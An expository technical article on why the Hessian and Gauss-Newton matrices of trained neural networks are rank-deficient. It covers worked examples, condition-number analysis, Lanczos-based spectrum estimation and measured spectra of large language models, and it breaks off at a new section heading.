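# Rank deficiency of the Hessian and Gauss-Newton matrices in trained neural networks

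## Curvature matrices, their rank and their null space

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters (weights and biases) to reduce a loss function, which measures the network's errors on a set of examples. The first derivatives of the loss form the gradient, which gives the slope in each parameter direction. The second derivatives measure curvature, or how quickly that slope changes as the parameters move. For a network with p parameters, they form a symmetric p × p matrix called the Hessian. Near the end of training, much of the Hessian often comes from the Gauss-Newton matrix, a simpler matrix built from the first derivatives of the network's outputs.

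In trained networks, both matrices have many eigenvalues at or very close to zero. A matrix with zero eigenvalues is rank-deficient, so it has no curvature along some directions in parameter space. The standard estimate of how fast gradient descent converges then fails, because it divides by the smallest eigenvalue. Second-order optimisers also fail, because they multiply the gradient by the inverse of a curvature matrix, and a rank-deficient matrix has no inverse.

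### The loss, the Jacobian and the Hessian

Suppose the training set holds N inputs xᵢ with targets yᵢ, and the network computes K outputs f(xᵢ, θ) from an input and a vector θ of p parameters. The loss is an average over the data:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the loss on a single prediction. It is usually squared loss, ½‖f − y‖², for regression and cross-entropy for classification. For cross-entropy, softmax turns the K outputs into probabilities, σₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class.

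The Jacobian Jᵢ is the K × p matrix whose entry in row k and column r is ∂fₖ(xᵢ)/∂θᵣ, the sensitivity of output k to parameter r. Stacking these matrices for all N inputs gives the full NK × p Jacobian J. The loss Hessian H is the p × p matrix whose entry in row r and column s is ∂²L/∂θᵣ∂θₛ.

A small step v away from θ changes the loss by about ∇L·v + ½vᵀHv and the gradient by about Hv. The vectors that H can output are therefore the changes the gradient can undergo from one training step to the next, which is why Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021) study them in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*.

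### Eigenvalues, rank and null space

A symmetric p × p matrix H has p mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. H only scales each eigenvector v, so Hv = λv, where the factor λ is the eigenvalue. If H is the Hessian and v has unit length, λ is the second derivative of the loss along v. The loss curves upward along v if λ is positive and downward if it is negative. If λ is zero, a step along v leaves the gradient unchanged to first order.

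The rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero span the null space, the set of vectors that the matrix sends to zero. The dimension of the null space is the rank deficiency, which equals p minus the rank. The remaining eigenvectors span the range, the set of all vectors the matrix can output.

Zero curvature is easy to confuse with flatness. A flat direction is one tangent to a curve along which the loss stays constant. At a minimum, flatness is the stronger property. The one-parameter loss θ⁴ has second derivative zero at θ = 0 and yet rises on both sides. In the other direction the implication does hold at a minimum: if the loss is constant along a curve θ(t), differentiating twice gives

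θ′ᵀHθ′ + ∇L·θ″ = 0

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so θ′ᵀHθ′ is also zero. Since H has no negative eigenvalues there, Hθ′ = 0. Away from a minimum, the term containing the gradient can be nonzero, so the loss can have large curvature in a flat direction.

### The Gauss-Newton decomposition

The chain rule splits H into two parts with very different behaviour. The gradient of the loss on one example is

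∂ℓ/∂θᵣ = Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂fₖ)(∂fₖ/∂θᵣ)

Each term is a product, so a second differentiation gives two kinds of term. In one, the derivative acts on ∂ℓ/∂fₖ, which depends on θ only through the outputs, and produces second derivatives of the loss between two first derivatives of the network. In the other it acts on ∂fₖ/∂θᵣ and produces second derivatives of the network. Averaged over the data:

H = (1/N) Σᵢ JᵢᵀMᵢJᵢ + (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ (∂ℓᵢ/∂fₖ) ∇²fₖ(xᵢ)

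Mᵢ is the K × K matrix of second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs. The first sum is G, the Gauss-Newton matrix. Singh and colleagues call it the outer-product Hessian and coined the name functional Hessian for the second sum.

For squared loss, Mᵢ is the identity, so G = (1/N)JᵀJ, and the weights on the functional Hessian are the errors fₖ − yₖ. For cross-entropy, Mᵢ = diag(σ) − σσᵀ, and the weights are σₖ − 1 for the correct class and σₖ for the others. This Mᵢ always has a zero eigenvalue, with the all-ones vector as an eigenvector, because adding the same constant to every output does not change the softmax probabilities.

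G is also the Hessian of the loss when the network is replaced by its first-order Taylor expansion around the current parameters. The second derivatives of a linear function are zero, so only the first sum is left. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two constructions agree and uses the linearized one as the definition. Both standard losses are convex in the outputs, and a convex function of a linear function is convex, so G never has negative eigenvalues, whereas H can have them.

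G also depends on which operations count as part of the network and which as part of the loss. Moving the softmax from one to the other changes G but not H, because the total function stays the same. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) follows an earlier recommendation to put the softmax in the loss, which leaves less of the computation to linearise and brings G slightly closer to H. The formulas above use that convention.

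Under squared loss, the functional Hessian shrinks with the errors, so G approximates H better as the fit improves and equals it at a perfect fit. Zhao, Singh and Lucchi (2024), in *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks*, add that sufficiently wide networks behave like linear models throughout gradient descent, so G stays close to H from the start. Under cross-entropy, a small error does not by itself make G the dominant part of H. As the probability on the correct class approaches 1, Mᵢ and the weights on the functional Hessian go to zero at the same rate. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, observed G shrinking in this way when they trained five three-layer networks of width 2,000 with cross-entropy on 100 artificial examples in two classes. The largest eigenvalue of G fell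 towards zero, while the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ/N hardly changed.

### A network with two parameters

A minimal example is the network f(x) = abx, with weights a and b, fitted to the single point x = 1, y = 1. The loss is ½(ab − 1)², with gradient (ab − 1)(b, a), and the network's Jacobian is the row (b, a). G therefore has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entries ab. The functional Hessian has diagonal entries 0 and off-diagonal entries ab − 1, so H has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entries 2ab − 1.

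| Point (a, b) | Loss | Eigenvalues of H | Eigenvalues of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| (2, 0.5) | 0 | 4.25 and 0 | 4.25 and 0 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.125 | 1 and 0.25 | 1.25 and 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 and −1 | 0 and 0 |

The minima form the curve ab = 1. At (1, 1) the errors are zero, H equals G, and the null space is the line through (1, −1), which is tangent to the curve. Every other minimum also has exactly one zero eigenvalue, and the nonzero one is a² + b². *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) treats the same example and notes that gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps keeps Q = a² − b² constant. The starting point thus fixes the minimum that training reaches, and with it the nonzero eigenvalue, which is √(Q² + 4). (The paper prints twice this value, which is a slip, since the eigenvalues at a minimum must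 add up to the diagonal sum a² + b².)

At (1, 0.5) H has full rank while G has rank 1. The null direction of G is (1, −0.5), tangent to the curve ab = 0.5, on which the loss is constant. H still has positive curvature along this flat direction. A straight step of t times (1, −0.5) changes the product ab to 0.5(1 − t²), which increases the error and raises the loss by about 0.25t². The gradient is not zero here, and the term ∇L·θ″ from the flatness calculation accounts for all of this curvature. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates the same mechanism with the loss (x² + y² − 1)², whose minima form a circle. Moving around the circle does not change the loss, and at the minimum (1, 0) the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue in the y direction. At a point (x, 0) outside the circle, the curvature in that direction is 4(x² − 1),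 which is positive.

At the origin, the Jacobian is (0, 0), so G is the zero matrix and H equals the functional Hessian. H has eigenvalue −1 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1), so the origin is a saddle point. The loss is constant at ½ along the a-axis, but the a-axis is not in the null space of H, because H maps (1, 0) to (0, −1). When H has eigenvalues of both signs, their contributions to the curvature along a direction can cancel, so the curvature can be zero even if the direction is not in the null space.

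The example also contradicts a remark by Martens that H and G coincide wherever both are defined in networks with piecewise-linear activation functions such as the ReLU, max(s, 0). The network abx has no nonlinear activation, yet its H and G differ at every point off the curve ab = 1. The activations of such networks contribute no second derivatives, but the remark omits those that arise because the weights of successive layers multiply each other, such as ∂²(abx)/∂a∂b = x.

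### The Fisher matrix and the tangent kernel

Two other matrices turn up in the literature on neural-network curvature, and results about one often carry over to G.

The Fisher information matrix comes from statistics. It treats the network's outputs as the parameters of a probability distribution r(y | f) over targets, with loss −log r. Squared loss corresponds to a normal distribution with mean f and unit variance, and cross-entropy to the softmax probabilities. The Fisher matrix F is the average, over the training inputs and over targets drawn from the network's own predicted distribution, of the outer product ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of log r with respect to θ. By the chain rule g = Jᵢᵀu, with u the gradient of log r with respect to the outputs. The Jacobian does not depend on the target, so it comes out of the average over targets and leaves

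F = (1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ E[uuᵀ] Jᵢ

This is G with E[uuᵀ] in place of Mᵢ. For cross-entropy, u is the one-hot vector of the drawn class minus σ, so E[uuᵀ] = diag(σ) − σσᵀ = Mᵢ. For squared loss, u = y − f has identity covariance, so again F = G. Martens proves that F = G whenever r belongs to an exponential family and the outputs are its natural parameters. In that case the second derivatives of log r with respect to the outputs do not depend on y, so averaging over y does not change them.

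A near namesake, the empirical Fisher, is a different matrix. It uses the actual training targets in place of targets drawn from the model. Martens gives a one-parameter case, f = θ with the single target 0, so that the loss is ½θ². The Fisher matrix is 1, the true curvature, everywhere. The empirical Fisher is θ² and disappears at the minimum. (Karakida and colleagues use the same name for F itself, averaged over a finite set of inputs, so the label alone settles nothing.)

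The neural tangent kernel matrix is JJᵀ. It is NK × NK, with a row and a column for each pair of a data point and an output, whereas JᵀJ has a row and a column for each parameter. The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If JᵀJv = λv with λ ≠ 0, then Jv is nonzero, and multiplying both sides by J gives (JJᵀ)(Jv) = λ(Jv). The converse follows in the same way by multiplying by Jᵀ. Under squared loss, the nonzero eigenvalues of G are therefore those of the tangent kernel divided by N. In the two-parameter network, the kernel is the single number a² + b², which is the nonzero eigenvalue of G at every point in the table where G has one.

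If JᵀJv = 0, then vᵀJᵀJv = ‖Jv‖² = 0, so Jv = 0. Under squared loss, the null space of G is therefore the set of parameter directions that, to first order, change no output on any training example. J has NK rows, so G has rank at most NK. For a network with a million parameters and ten outputs, fitted to 1,000 examples, G has at least 990,000 zero eigenvalues, whatever the architecture.

With cross-entropy, the matrices Mᵢ stand between the Jacobians, so the eigenvalues of G no longer match those of JJᵀ, but a similar kernel still exists. Dangel and colleagues factor each Mᵢ as SᵢSᵢᵀ, which gives G = VVᵀ for a matrix V with p rows and NK columns. *ViViT* (2021), a method for computing with G through this factorisation, uses a determinant identity to show that, when p > NK, the spectrum of G consists of p − NK zeros and the spectrum of the small matrix VᵀV. Because each Mᵢ has rank at most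 K − 1, the bound on the rank of G tightens to N(K − 1), or 9,000 in the example above. The null space grows to include directions that shift all of an example's outputs by the same amount.

This counting argument does not apply to H. The two-parameter network has NK = 1, but its Hessian has rank 2 at (1, 0.5). The argument also doesn't help with G when NK exceeds p, as it does for a small network on a large dataset. Any zero eigenvalues of G must then come from the network or the data.

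### The condition number and why it fails

Gradient descent with step size η moves the parameters by −η∇L at each step. The classical analysis of its speed assumes a quadratic loss ½wᵀAw in which all eigenvalues of A are positive, so w = 0 is the only minimum. The gradient is Aw, and one step replaces w by (I − ηA)w. Each step therefore multiplies the magnitude of w's component along the i-th eigenvector of A by |1 − ηλᵢ|, where λᵢ is the corresponding eigenvalue.

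The slowest component sets the overall rate. Since 1 − ηλ is linear in λ, the worst factor belongs to one of the two extreme eigenvalues, and the rate is the larger of |1 − ηλₘₐₓ| and |1 − ηλₘᵢₙ|. A larger step speeds up the component with the smallest eigenvalue until the one with the largest begins to overshoot. The best compromise, as *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) derives it, makes the two factors equal:

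ηλₘₐₓ − 1 = 1 − ηλₘᵢₙ, so η = 2/(λₘₐₓ + λₘᵢₙ)

This step size gives a factor of (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) per step, where κ = λₘₐₓ/λₘᵢₙ is the condition number. With κ = 1, a single step reaches the minimum. With κ = 10, the factor is about 0.82, and cutting the distance to the minimum a thousandfold takes 35 steps. With κ = 1,000, it takes about 3,450.

If one eigenvalue is zero, κ is infinite, the factor is 1, and the bound does not guarantee any progress. The bound is correct for the distance to w = 0, since the component of w in the null space never changes. But the loss does not depend on that component, so every point in the null space is a minimum, and w = 0 is no better than any other.

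The two-parameter network behaves the same way. Its Hessian has an infinite condition number at every minimum, yet two steps of gradient descent with step size 0.5, starting from a = 1.1, b = 0.8, reduce the loss from 0.0072 to about 0.00000002. The weights end near (1.15, 0.87), some way along the curve of minima from (1, 1). The squared length of the gradient is (ab − 1)²(a² + b²), which is 2(a² + b²) times the loss. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition requires the squared gradient to be at least some constant 2μ times the gap to the minimum loss, and it allows whole curves of minima. *Optimal Asymptotic Rates for (Stochastic) Gradient Descent under the Local PL-Condition* (2026) proves that the quadratic rate carries over, near the minima and under suitable assumptions, to smooth losses that satisfy this condition. In the example, the nonzero eigenvalue a² + b² sets μ near a minimum, and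 the zero eigenvalue does not affect it.

So a finite number should replace κ. Zhao and colleagues use the pseudo-condition number, which divides by the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, arguing that gradient-based training effectively does not move into the null space of G. That claim needs checking. The definition also assumes that one can distinguish a zero eigenvalue from a very small one. With two parameters this takes a line of algebra, but for a network with millions of parameters the eigenvalues must be measured numerically.

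## What measured spectra show, and when an eigenvalue counts as zero

A computer can find every eigenvalue of a small network's Hessian H. Multiplying H by the r-th coordinate vector gives its r-th column, so p multiplications build the whole matrix, which a standard routine then diagonalises. Diagonalisation takes on the order of p³ operations, which restricts exact spectra to networks with at most tens of thousands of parameters. For larger networks, researchers estimate the distribution of the eigenvalues, and this estimate is least accurate near zero.

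### Exact spectra of small networks

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, computed exact spectra for ReLU networks with two hidden layers and between 18 and 434 parameters, trained to separate two clusters of points in the plane. After training, each spectrum had two eigenvalues far from the rest, which the literature calls outliers. Larger networks had no more outliers, but they had more eigenvalues at and around zero, a group known as the near-zero bulk. The pattern was the same with squared loss. When the researchers widened the clusters until they overlapped, the two outliers grew by more than they varied across 5,000 random starting points.

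*Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) tested that claim by varying the size of the network while keeping the data fixed. Four networks, with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden units, were trained on the same 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. An earlier version of the paper gives their parameter counts, from 7,960 to 55,660. The right edge of the spectrum kept its shape as the network grew sevenfold. A few small negative eigenvalues remained after training, and they made up the same share of the spectrum in every network. The lowest was about a thousandth the size of the largest positive eigenvalues. In a further network of about 5,000 parameters, almost all eigenvalues were at or near zero, even at the random starting point.

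Sagun and colleagues explain the zeros with the counting argument that bounds the rank of G. With 1,000 images and ten classes, that bound is 9,000, so at least 46,660 of the 55,660 eigenvalues of G are exactly zero in the largest network. In the smallest network, the bound exceeds the number of parameters, so it does not imply any zeros. Yet the 2016 study had already found the Hessians of small MNIST networks extremely singular. To extend the counting argument from G to H, Sagun and colleagues assume that the errors are uncorrelated with the second derivatives of the outputs, so that the functional Hessian averages out.

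Their other experiment varied the data. They drew points from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions and trained networks of 4,022 to 5,510 parameters to tell the clusters apart. The main text reports exactly as many outliers as clusters. Their full results are less tidy, because someone has to decide where the outliers end. They tried three rules: cut at the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues, cut at the largest ratio, or pick a threshold by eye where the sorted curve bends. Some of the counts were:

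| Activation and training | Clusters | Largest gap | Largest ratio | Threshold by eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, gradient descent | 5 | 2 | 17 | none found |
| ReLU, gradient descent | 10 | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| ReLU, gradient descent | 20 | 4 | 21 | 21 |
| ReLU, stochastic gradient descent | 10 | 2 | 14 | 15 |
| ReLU, stochastic gradient descent | 50 | 50 | 51 | 49 |

In the fifteen ReLU runs, setting the threshold by eye gave a count of large eigenvalues within one of the number of clusters thirteen times, compared with eleven times for the largest gap and seven for the largest ratio. With tanh, the automatic rules matched the number of clusters only when there were two clusters. These rules count eigenvalues that are well separated from the rest, and a cutoff is even harder to justify near zero, where the eigenvalues are crowded together.

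### Estimating a spectrum without the matrix

The Hessian of a network with 28 million parameters has about 8 × 10¹⁴ entries, which would take about three petabytes to store as 32-bit numbers. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, Papyan (2018) estimated the spectrum of a Hessian this size on a single GPU without forming the matrix.

The method needs only the product Hv for a given vector v. The quantity ∇L·v is a single number that depends on θ, and its gradient is Hv. Automatic differentiation, the technique that software uses to compute gradients by applying the chain rule to each operation in a program, can therefore compute Hv by differentiating twice, at the cost of a few ordinary gradients. The Lanczos algorithm, which dates from 1950, builds a small matrix from such products:

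1. Draw a random vector and scale it to unit length. Call it v₁.
2. Compute Hv₁ and let α₁ = v₁·Hv₁. Subtract α₁v₁ from Hv₁. The remainder is perpendicular to v₁. Call its length β₁, and scale it to unit length to get v₂.
3. At each later step m, compute Hvₘ, subtract its components along vₘ and vₘ₋₁, and scale what remains to get vₘ₊₁.
4. After M steps, put the numbers α on the diagonal of an M × M matrix T and the numbers β on either side of it. Every other entry is zero.

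Subtracting two components is enough because H is symmetric. The component of Hvₘ along an earlier vector vⱼ is vⱼ·Hvₘ = (Hvⱼ)·vₘ. By construction, Hvⱼ is a combination of v₁ to vⱼ₊₁. These are all perpendicular to vₘ when j < m − 1, so the component is zero.

The eigenvalues θₘ of T, known as Ritz values, stand in for the spectrum of H. Each carries a weight wₘ, the square of the first entry of the corresponding unit eigenvector of T. To see what the weights mean, expand the starting vector in the eigenvectors uᵢ of H. It has a share (v₁·uᵢ)² along each of them. The shares sum to 1 and, since v₁ is random, average 1/p each, so the eigenvalues weighted by these shares give a fair sample of the spectrum. The M Ritz values reproduce that weighted spectrum in the following sense:

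v₁ᵀHʲv₁ = Σₘ wₘθₘʲ for j = 0, 1, …, 2M − 1

The M Ritz values and their weights match the total weight, mean, mean square and every further moment, up to the (2M − 1)th, of the spectrum as weighted by the starting vector. Gaussian quadrature, the classical rule for replacing an integral by a sum over a few well-chosen points, has this property, and the whole procedure is called stochastic Lanczos quadrature. To draw a smooth curve, one replaces each Ritz value with a narrow Gaussian bump and may average over several random starting vectors.

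The width of the bump limits the curve's resolution. Papyan rescales the spectrum to run from −1 to 1 and takes 128 steps, and the recipe then gives bumps about 0.005 wide. The largest eigenvalues set this scale, and any eigenvalue within about 0.005 of zero on it disappears into the central peak. Papyan therefore first finds the outliers, by repeatedly multiplying a block of vectors by H, and removes them. The remaining spectrum spans a shorter range, so the same number of steps resolves it more finely.

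Rounding errors cause a second problem. The vectors v₁, v₂, … gradually stop being perpendicular, and T acquires "ghosts", extra copies of eigenvalues that the algorithm has already found. The cure is to keep all the vectors and make each new one perpendicular to all the others. According to Papyan, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) did this in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, using 90 steps and ten GPUs for the CIFAR-10 image dataset. Papyan kept only three vectors and accepted the ghosts, having checked on artificial matrices that the overall shape survived. (Papyan also puts the running time of the other approach at M times higher, which overstates it. The extra work is of order M²p, which is small beside the Mnp of the Hessian-vector products when the number of examples n is in the tens of thousands.)

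### Networks with millions of parameters

Papyan applied the method to VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters, trained with stochastic gradient descent on four image datasets. The bulk and the outliers appeared at this scale too, again with about as many outliers as classes. Ghorbani and colleagues independently confirmed this pattern. The outliers are a tiny part of the spectrum, but Papyan cites earlier experiments in which gradients lay mostly along the outliers' eigenvectors.

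Papyan also estimated separate spectra for H, G and the functional Hessian. The outliers of H appeared in G at almost the same positions and were missing from the functional Hessian, while most of the bulk of H on the training data came from the functional Hessian. G grew early in training, peaked at about the time the training error stopped falling quickly, and then shrank until it was negligible beside the functional Hessian. This contradicts the assumption of Sagun and colleagues that the functional Hessian can be ignored. With 50,000 training images and ten classes, at least 98% of the eigenvalues of G are exactly zero, and Papyan attributes the peak at zero in the spectrum of H to the same excess of parameters over examples. But the counting argument is weaker for H in these networks, because the bound does not apply to the functional Hessian, which supplies most of the bulk.

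To explain why the number of outliers matches the number of classes, Sagun and colleagues suggested that examples from one class produce similar gradients, which add up to one large eigenvalue. Papyan made this precise by writing G as a weighted average of outer products of gradients. Each training example contributes one gradient for every class c′, computed as if its label were c′ and weighted by the probability that the network gives to c′. These gradients can be grouped by true class, and within each true class by c′. The C class averages produce the C outliers. The differences between the average for each pair of true class and c′ and the average for that true class produce a second group of about C² − 2C eigenvalues, or 80 for ten classes. The scatter of single examples within each pair produces the rest of the bulk. When Papyan subtracted each of these parts from G, the corresponding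 part of the spectrum vanished.

The match between the number of outliers and the number of classes does not carry over to regression. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani (2026) trained a three-layer ReLU network with a single output on a regression problem. Its Hessian still had outliers, and their number grew in proportion to the input dimension.

A gap in an estimated spectrum can be an artifact of the estimation. To examine small eigenvalues, Papyan estimated the spectrum of G on a logarithmic scale with 2,048 steps, after adding 10⁻⁵ to every eigenvalue to keep the logarithm finite. For a network trained on 13 images per class, the estimate had a gap between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. Papyan attributes this gap, which looks like a clean separation between zero and nonzero eigenvalues, to taking too few steps. Adding 10⁻⁵ also puts eigenvalues of 10⁻⁷ and zero at practically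 the same place on the plot.

### Language models

Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, extended stochastic Lanczos quadrature to a 70-billion-parameter language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with software that spreads the Hessian-vector products over several GPUs. At this size, one vector takes 280 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. Keeping ten of them would exceed the memory of all eight GPUs in the machine, so Granziol did without the step that keeps the vectors perpendicular. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, several ghosts appeared within 25 steps. Granziol therefore recommends fewer than 20 steps and usually took 10 for the largest models. Two such runs on the 70-billion-parameter model gave these estimates:

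| | WikiText (25% of the data) | RealNews (1% of the data) |
|---|---|---|
| Most negative Ritz value | −82,222 | −72,160 |
| Largest positive Ritz value | 21,408 | 23,686 |
| Ritz value with weight 1.0000 | 0.0145 | 0.0000011 |
| Total weight of the other nine | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

One eigenvalue carries an average weight of 1/p, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, so the nine other Ritz values together represent perhaps 50 eigenvalues in one run and 26 in the other. In each run, a single Ritz value represents the remaining 70 billion.

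Ten steps are too few to show how those 70 billion eigenvalues are distributed. The algorithm finds large, isolated eigenvalues first, so nine of the ten points go to the outliers, and the tenth lands near the average of everything else. If all the small eigenvalues equal 10⁻⁶, the matrix is full-rank. If half of them are exactly zero and the other half equal 2 × 10⁻⁶, the average is the same, and the mean square changes by only 10⁻¹². In the RealNews run, the outliers contribute about 0.005 to the mean square, and a change of 10⁻¹² is too small to alter a 32-bit number of that size. The higher moments differ by even less. Both matrices would therefore give the same ten Ritz values, though one has about half the rank of the other.

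Granziol suggests that a new random seed would probably have brought the value of 0.0145 down to something like 0.0000011, but the two runs also used different data, and the published numbers make the seed an unlikely cause of the gap. In exact arithmetic, the Ritz value with nearly all the weight is close to v₁ᵀHv₁, an estimate of the average eigenvalue computed from the starting vector v₁. For a random unit vector, the standard deviation of this estimate is about √2/p times the square root of the sum of squared eigenvalues, or 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the WikiText run. A different starting vector would therefore shift the estimate by a few millionths.

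Rounding error is a better explanation. Granziol argues that 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ is too large to dismiss as zero because it is about ten times machine precision, which is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for 32-bit numbers. But machine precision is a relative error. When a standard routine diagonalises a matrix in 32-bit arithmetic, the error in every eigenvalue, including the small ones, can be of the order of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ times the largest eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue here is 82,000, so the error can be about 0.01. If Granziol diagonalised T in 32-bit arithmetic, as the digits of the published values suggest, then 0.0145 may be entirely rounding error, and 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ is far below the possible error.

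Granziol also looked at single columns of the Hessian. In a 32-billion-parameter model, 99.99% of the entries in the sampled column were smaller than 10⁻⁷, which Granziol takes as evidence that the Hessian is sparse to within machine precision. This is weak evidence about rank, because a 32-bit number can represent values far smaller than 10⁻⁷ and many tiny entries can together produce a large eigenvalue. For example, a matrix with 32.8 billion rows whose entries all equal 10⁻⁹ has an eigenvalue of about 33.

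The large negative eigenvalues are better established, since the algorithm finds extreme eigenvalues first. They mean that the loss curves steeply downward in some directions, which Granziol calls strange for a trained model. G cannot have negative eigenvalues, so the functional Hessian must have one at least as negative as −82,000 on the WikiText data, and G is a poor substitute for H in this model. The choice of text may partly explain the negative eigenvalues. When Granziol ran Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model, on its public training data, they disappeared as the sample grew, but they remained on Wikipedia text.

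Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, went on to OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters and again found extremely large negative eigenvalues. They read this as a sign that the model had not memorised the text, and call the plot only indicative, since OpenAI has not published the training data. This run, too, took ten steps without keeping the vectors perpendicular. It replaced the second round of automatic differentiation with a difference of two gradients,

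Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε

which suits models whose parameters are spread across many machines. The step ε must be small enough for the approximation to hold and large enough for the difference to stand out from rounding error. With the best ε, Granziol and Juarev put the typical error of the product at about 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in the coarser 16-bit format that many models use. A bulk at 10⁻⁶ would lie below both. On a model with 160 million parameters, for which they could keep all the vectors perpendicular, the outliers stood out clearly for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻², the outliers were no longer distinct, and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix.

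### Low rank, or very many small eigenvalues

Granziol leaves open whether the Hessian has low rank or just very many nearly flat directions, and notes that the two are very different for theory. Some eigenvalues are provably zero. In large networks, the number of data points limits the rank of G enough to guarantee exact zeros, and *Depth, Not Data* (2026) counts the zero eigenvalues of G exactly for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. Eigenvalues can also be small without being zero, as in the three-layer regression network, where Arjevani found clusters of positive eigenvalues close to zero.

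Several measurements suggest a spectrum that tapers off gradually. Papyan fitted a power law to part of the spectrum of the functional Hessian, computed on test data for VGG11, and found that the eigenvalue density falls off as |λ|⁻²·⁷. A second fit, to a log-scale estimate that Papyan considers more precise, gave |λ|⁻²·². Both fits had an R² of 0.99, so a good fit does not determine the exponent. According to Granziol and Juarev, Tang and colleagues (2025) found power laws in image classifiers and in language models with fewer than a billion parameters. The shape can also depend on the data. The spectrum of Granziol's 1.5-billion-parameter model showed a power-law type of decay on news text, but on random data the eigenvalues filled a bounded interval with no outliers.

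A power law makes the numerical rank, the number of eigenvalues above a chosen threshold, depend heavily on the threshold. If the density falls as |λ|⁻²·⁷, the number of eigenvalues above a threshold τ is proportional to τ⁻¹·⁷, and lowering the threshold tenfold raises the count fiftyfold. With the exponent 2.2, the count rises sixteenfold. If the decay is instead exponential, with the k-th largest eigenvalue equal to λ₁e^(−ck) for a constant c, each tenfold lowering of the threshold adds the same 2.3/c eigenvalues, and the numerical rank hardly depends on the choice. Neither formula gives an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so neither can establish that a matrix has a null space. The power law must also break down at some point above zero, since it would otherwise imply infinitely many eigenvalues, and the fit does not describe the spectrum below that point.

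In *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models*, Asante, Chang and Li (2026) use the power law as an upper bound. They assume that the k-th eigenvalue is at most |λ₁|k^(−α) in size, with α above ½. Papyan's two fits correspond to α of about 0.6 and 0.8. From this assumption they prove that the total variance of their estimate of the Hessian's diagonal has a bound that does not grow with the number of parameters. Even a matrix of rank one satisfies the assumption, so their result holds whether or not the small eigenvalues are zero.

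So the threshold has to come from outside the spectrum, and it is usually based on rounding error. By default, the numerical library NumPy counts an eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix as zero if its absolute value is below p times machine precision times the largest. This works well for a matrix with a few thousand rows. But in 32-bit arithmetic, p times machine precision reaches 1 at 8.4 million parameters, and beyond that the rule assigns rank zero to every matrix.

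Another threshold comes from the length of training. Each step of gradient descent on a quadratic loss multiplies the error along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the eigenvalue. Training is stable only if η is below 2/λₘₐₓ, so this factor stays close to 1 for small eigenvalues. After T steps, any component of the error whose eigenvalue is positive but below λₘₐₓ/(2T) still has more than about a third of its original size. For 100,000 steps, the threshold is five millionths of the largest eigenvalue. Gradient descent makes little progress along directions below the threshold, so it makes no practical difference whether their eigenvalues are exactly zero. The threshold shrinks as training gets longer, so the same matrix can have a higher effective rank for a long run than for a short one.

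### Curvature that automatic differentiation misses

All of this assumes that the Hessian-vector products are right. For networks with ReLU activations, Arjevani gives a one-line example in which averaging second derivatives over the data gives the wrong answer for the expected loss, the average over the whole distribution that the data come from. Take the function max(x − w, 0), with a single parameter w and with x drawn from a standard normal distribution. For any fixed x, this is a straight line in w with one kink at w = x. Its second derivative is zero everywhere else, so automatic differentiation returns zero for practically every draw, and the average is zero too. The expected value over x, however, is a smooth curve. Its slope at w is minus the probability that x exceeds w, and its second derivative is

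(1/√(2π)) e^(−w²/2)

which is about 0.4 at w = 0. All of the curvature comes from the kinks.

With a finite sample, the measured curvature depends on the distance moved. If there are 1,000 draws, the kinks near w = 0 lie about 0.0025 apart, and the sample average is straight between them. A step of 0.1 crosses about 40 kinks, each of which changes the slope by 1/1,000, so the slope changes by about 0.04. Dividing that change by the step gives a curvature of about 0.4, while automatic differentiation gives zero.

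Sagun and colleagues computed their spectra from exact Hessian-vector products, mostly on ReLU networks, which leaves out the curvature contributed by the kinks in ReLU. The spectra are correct for the training loss at a single point, but a zero eigenvalue does not guarantee that the loss is flat over the length of a training step. Large language models mostly use smooth activation functions, which have no such kinks. In Arjevani's ReLU networks, a large group of eigenvalues stays near zero even in the Hessian of the expected loss, where the number of examples cannot limit the rank. Arjevani traces this to symmetries of a nearby, simpler network.

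## Why network structure limits the rank

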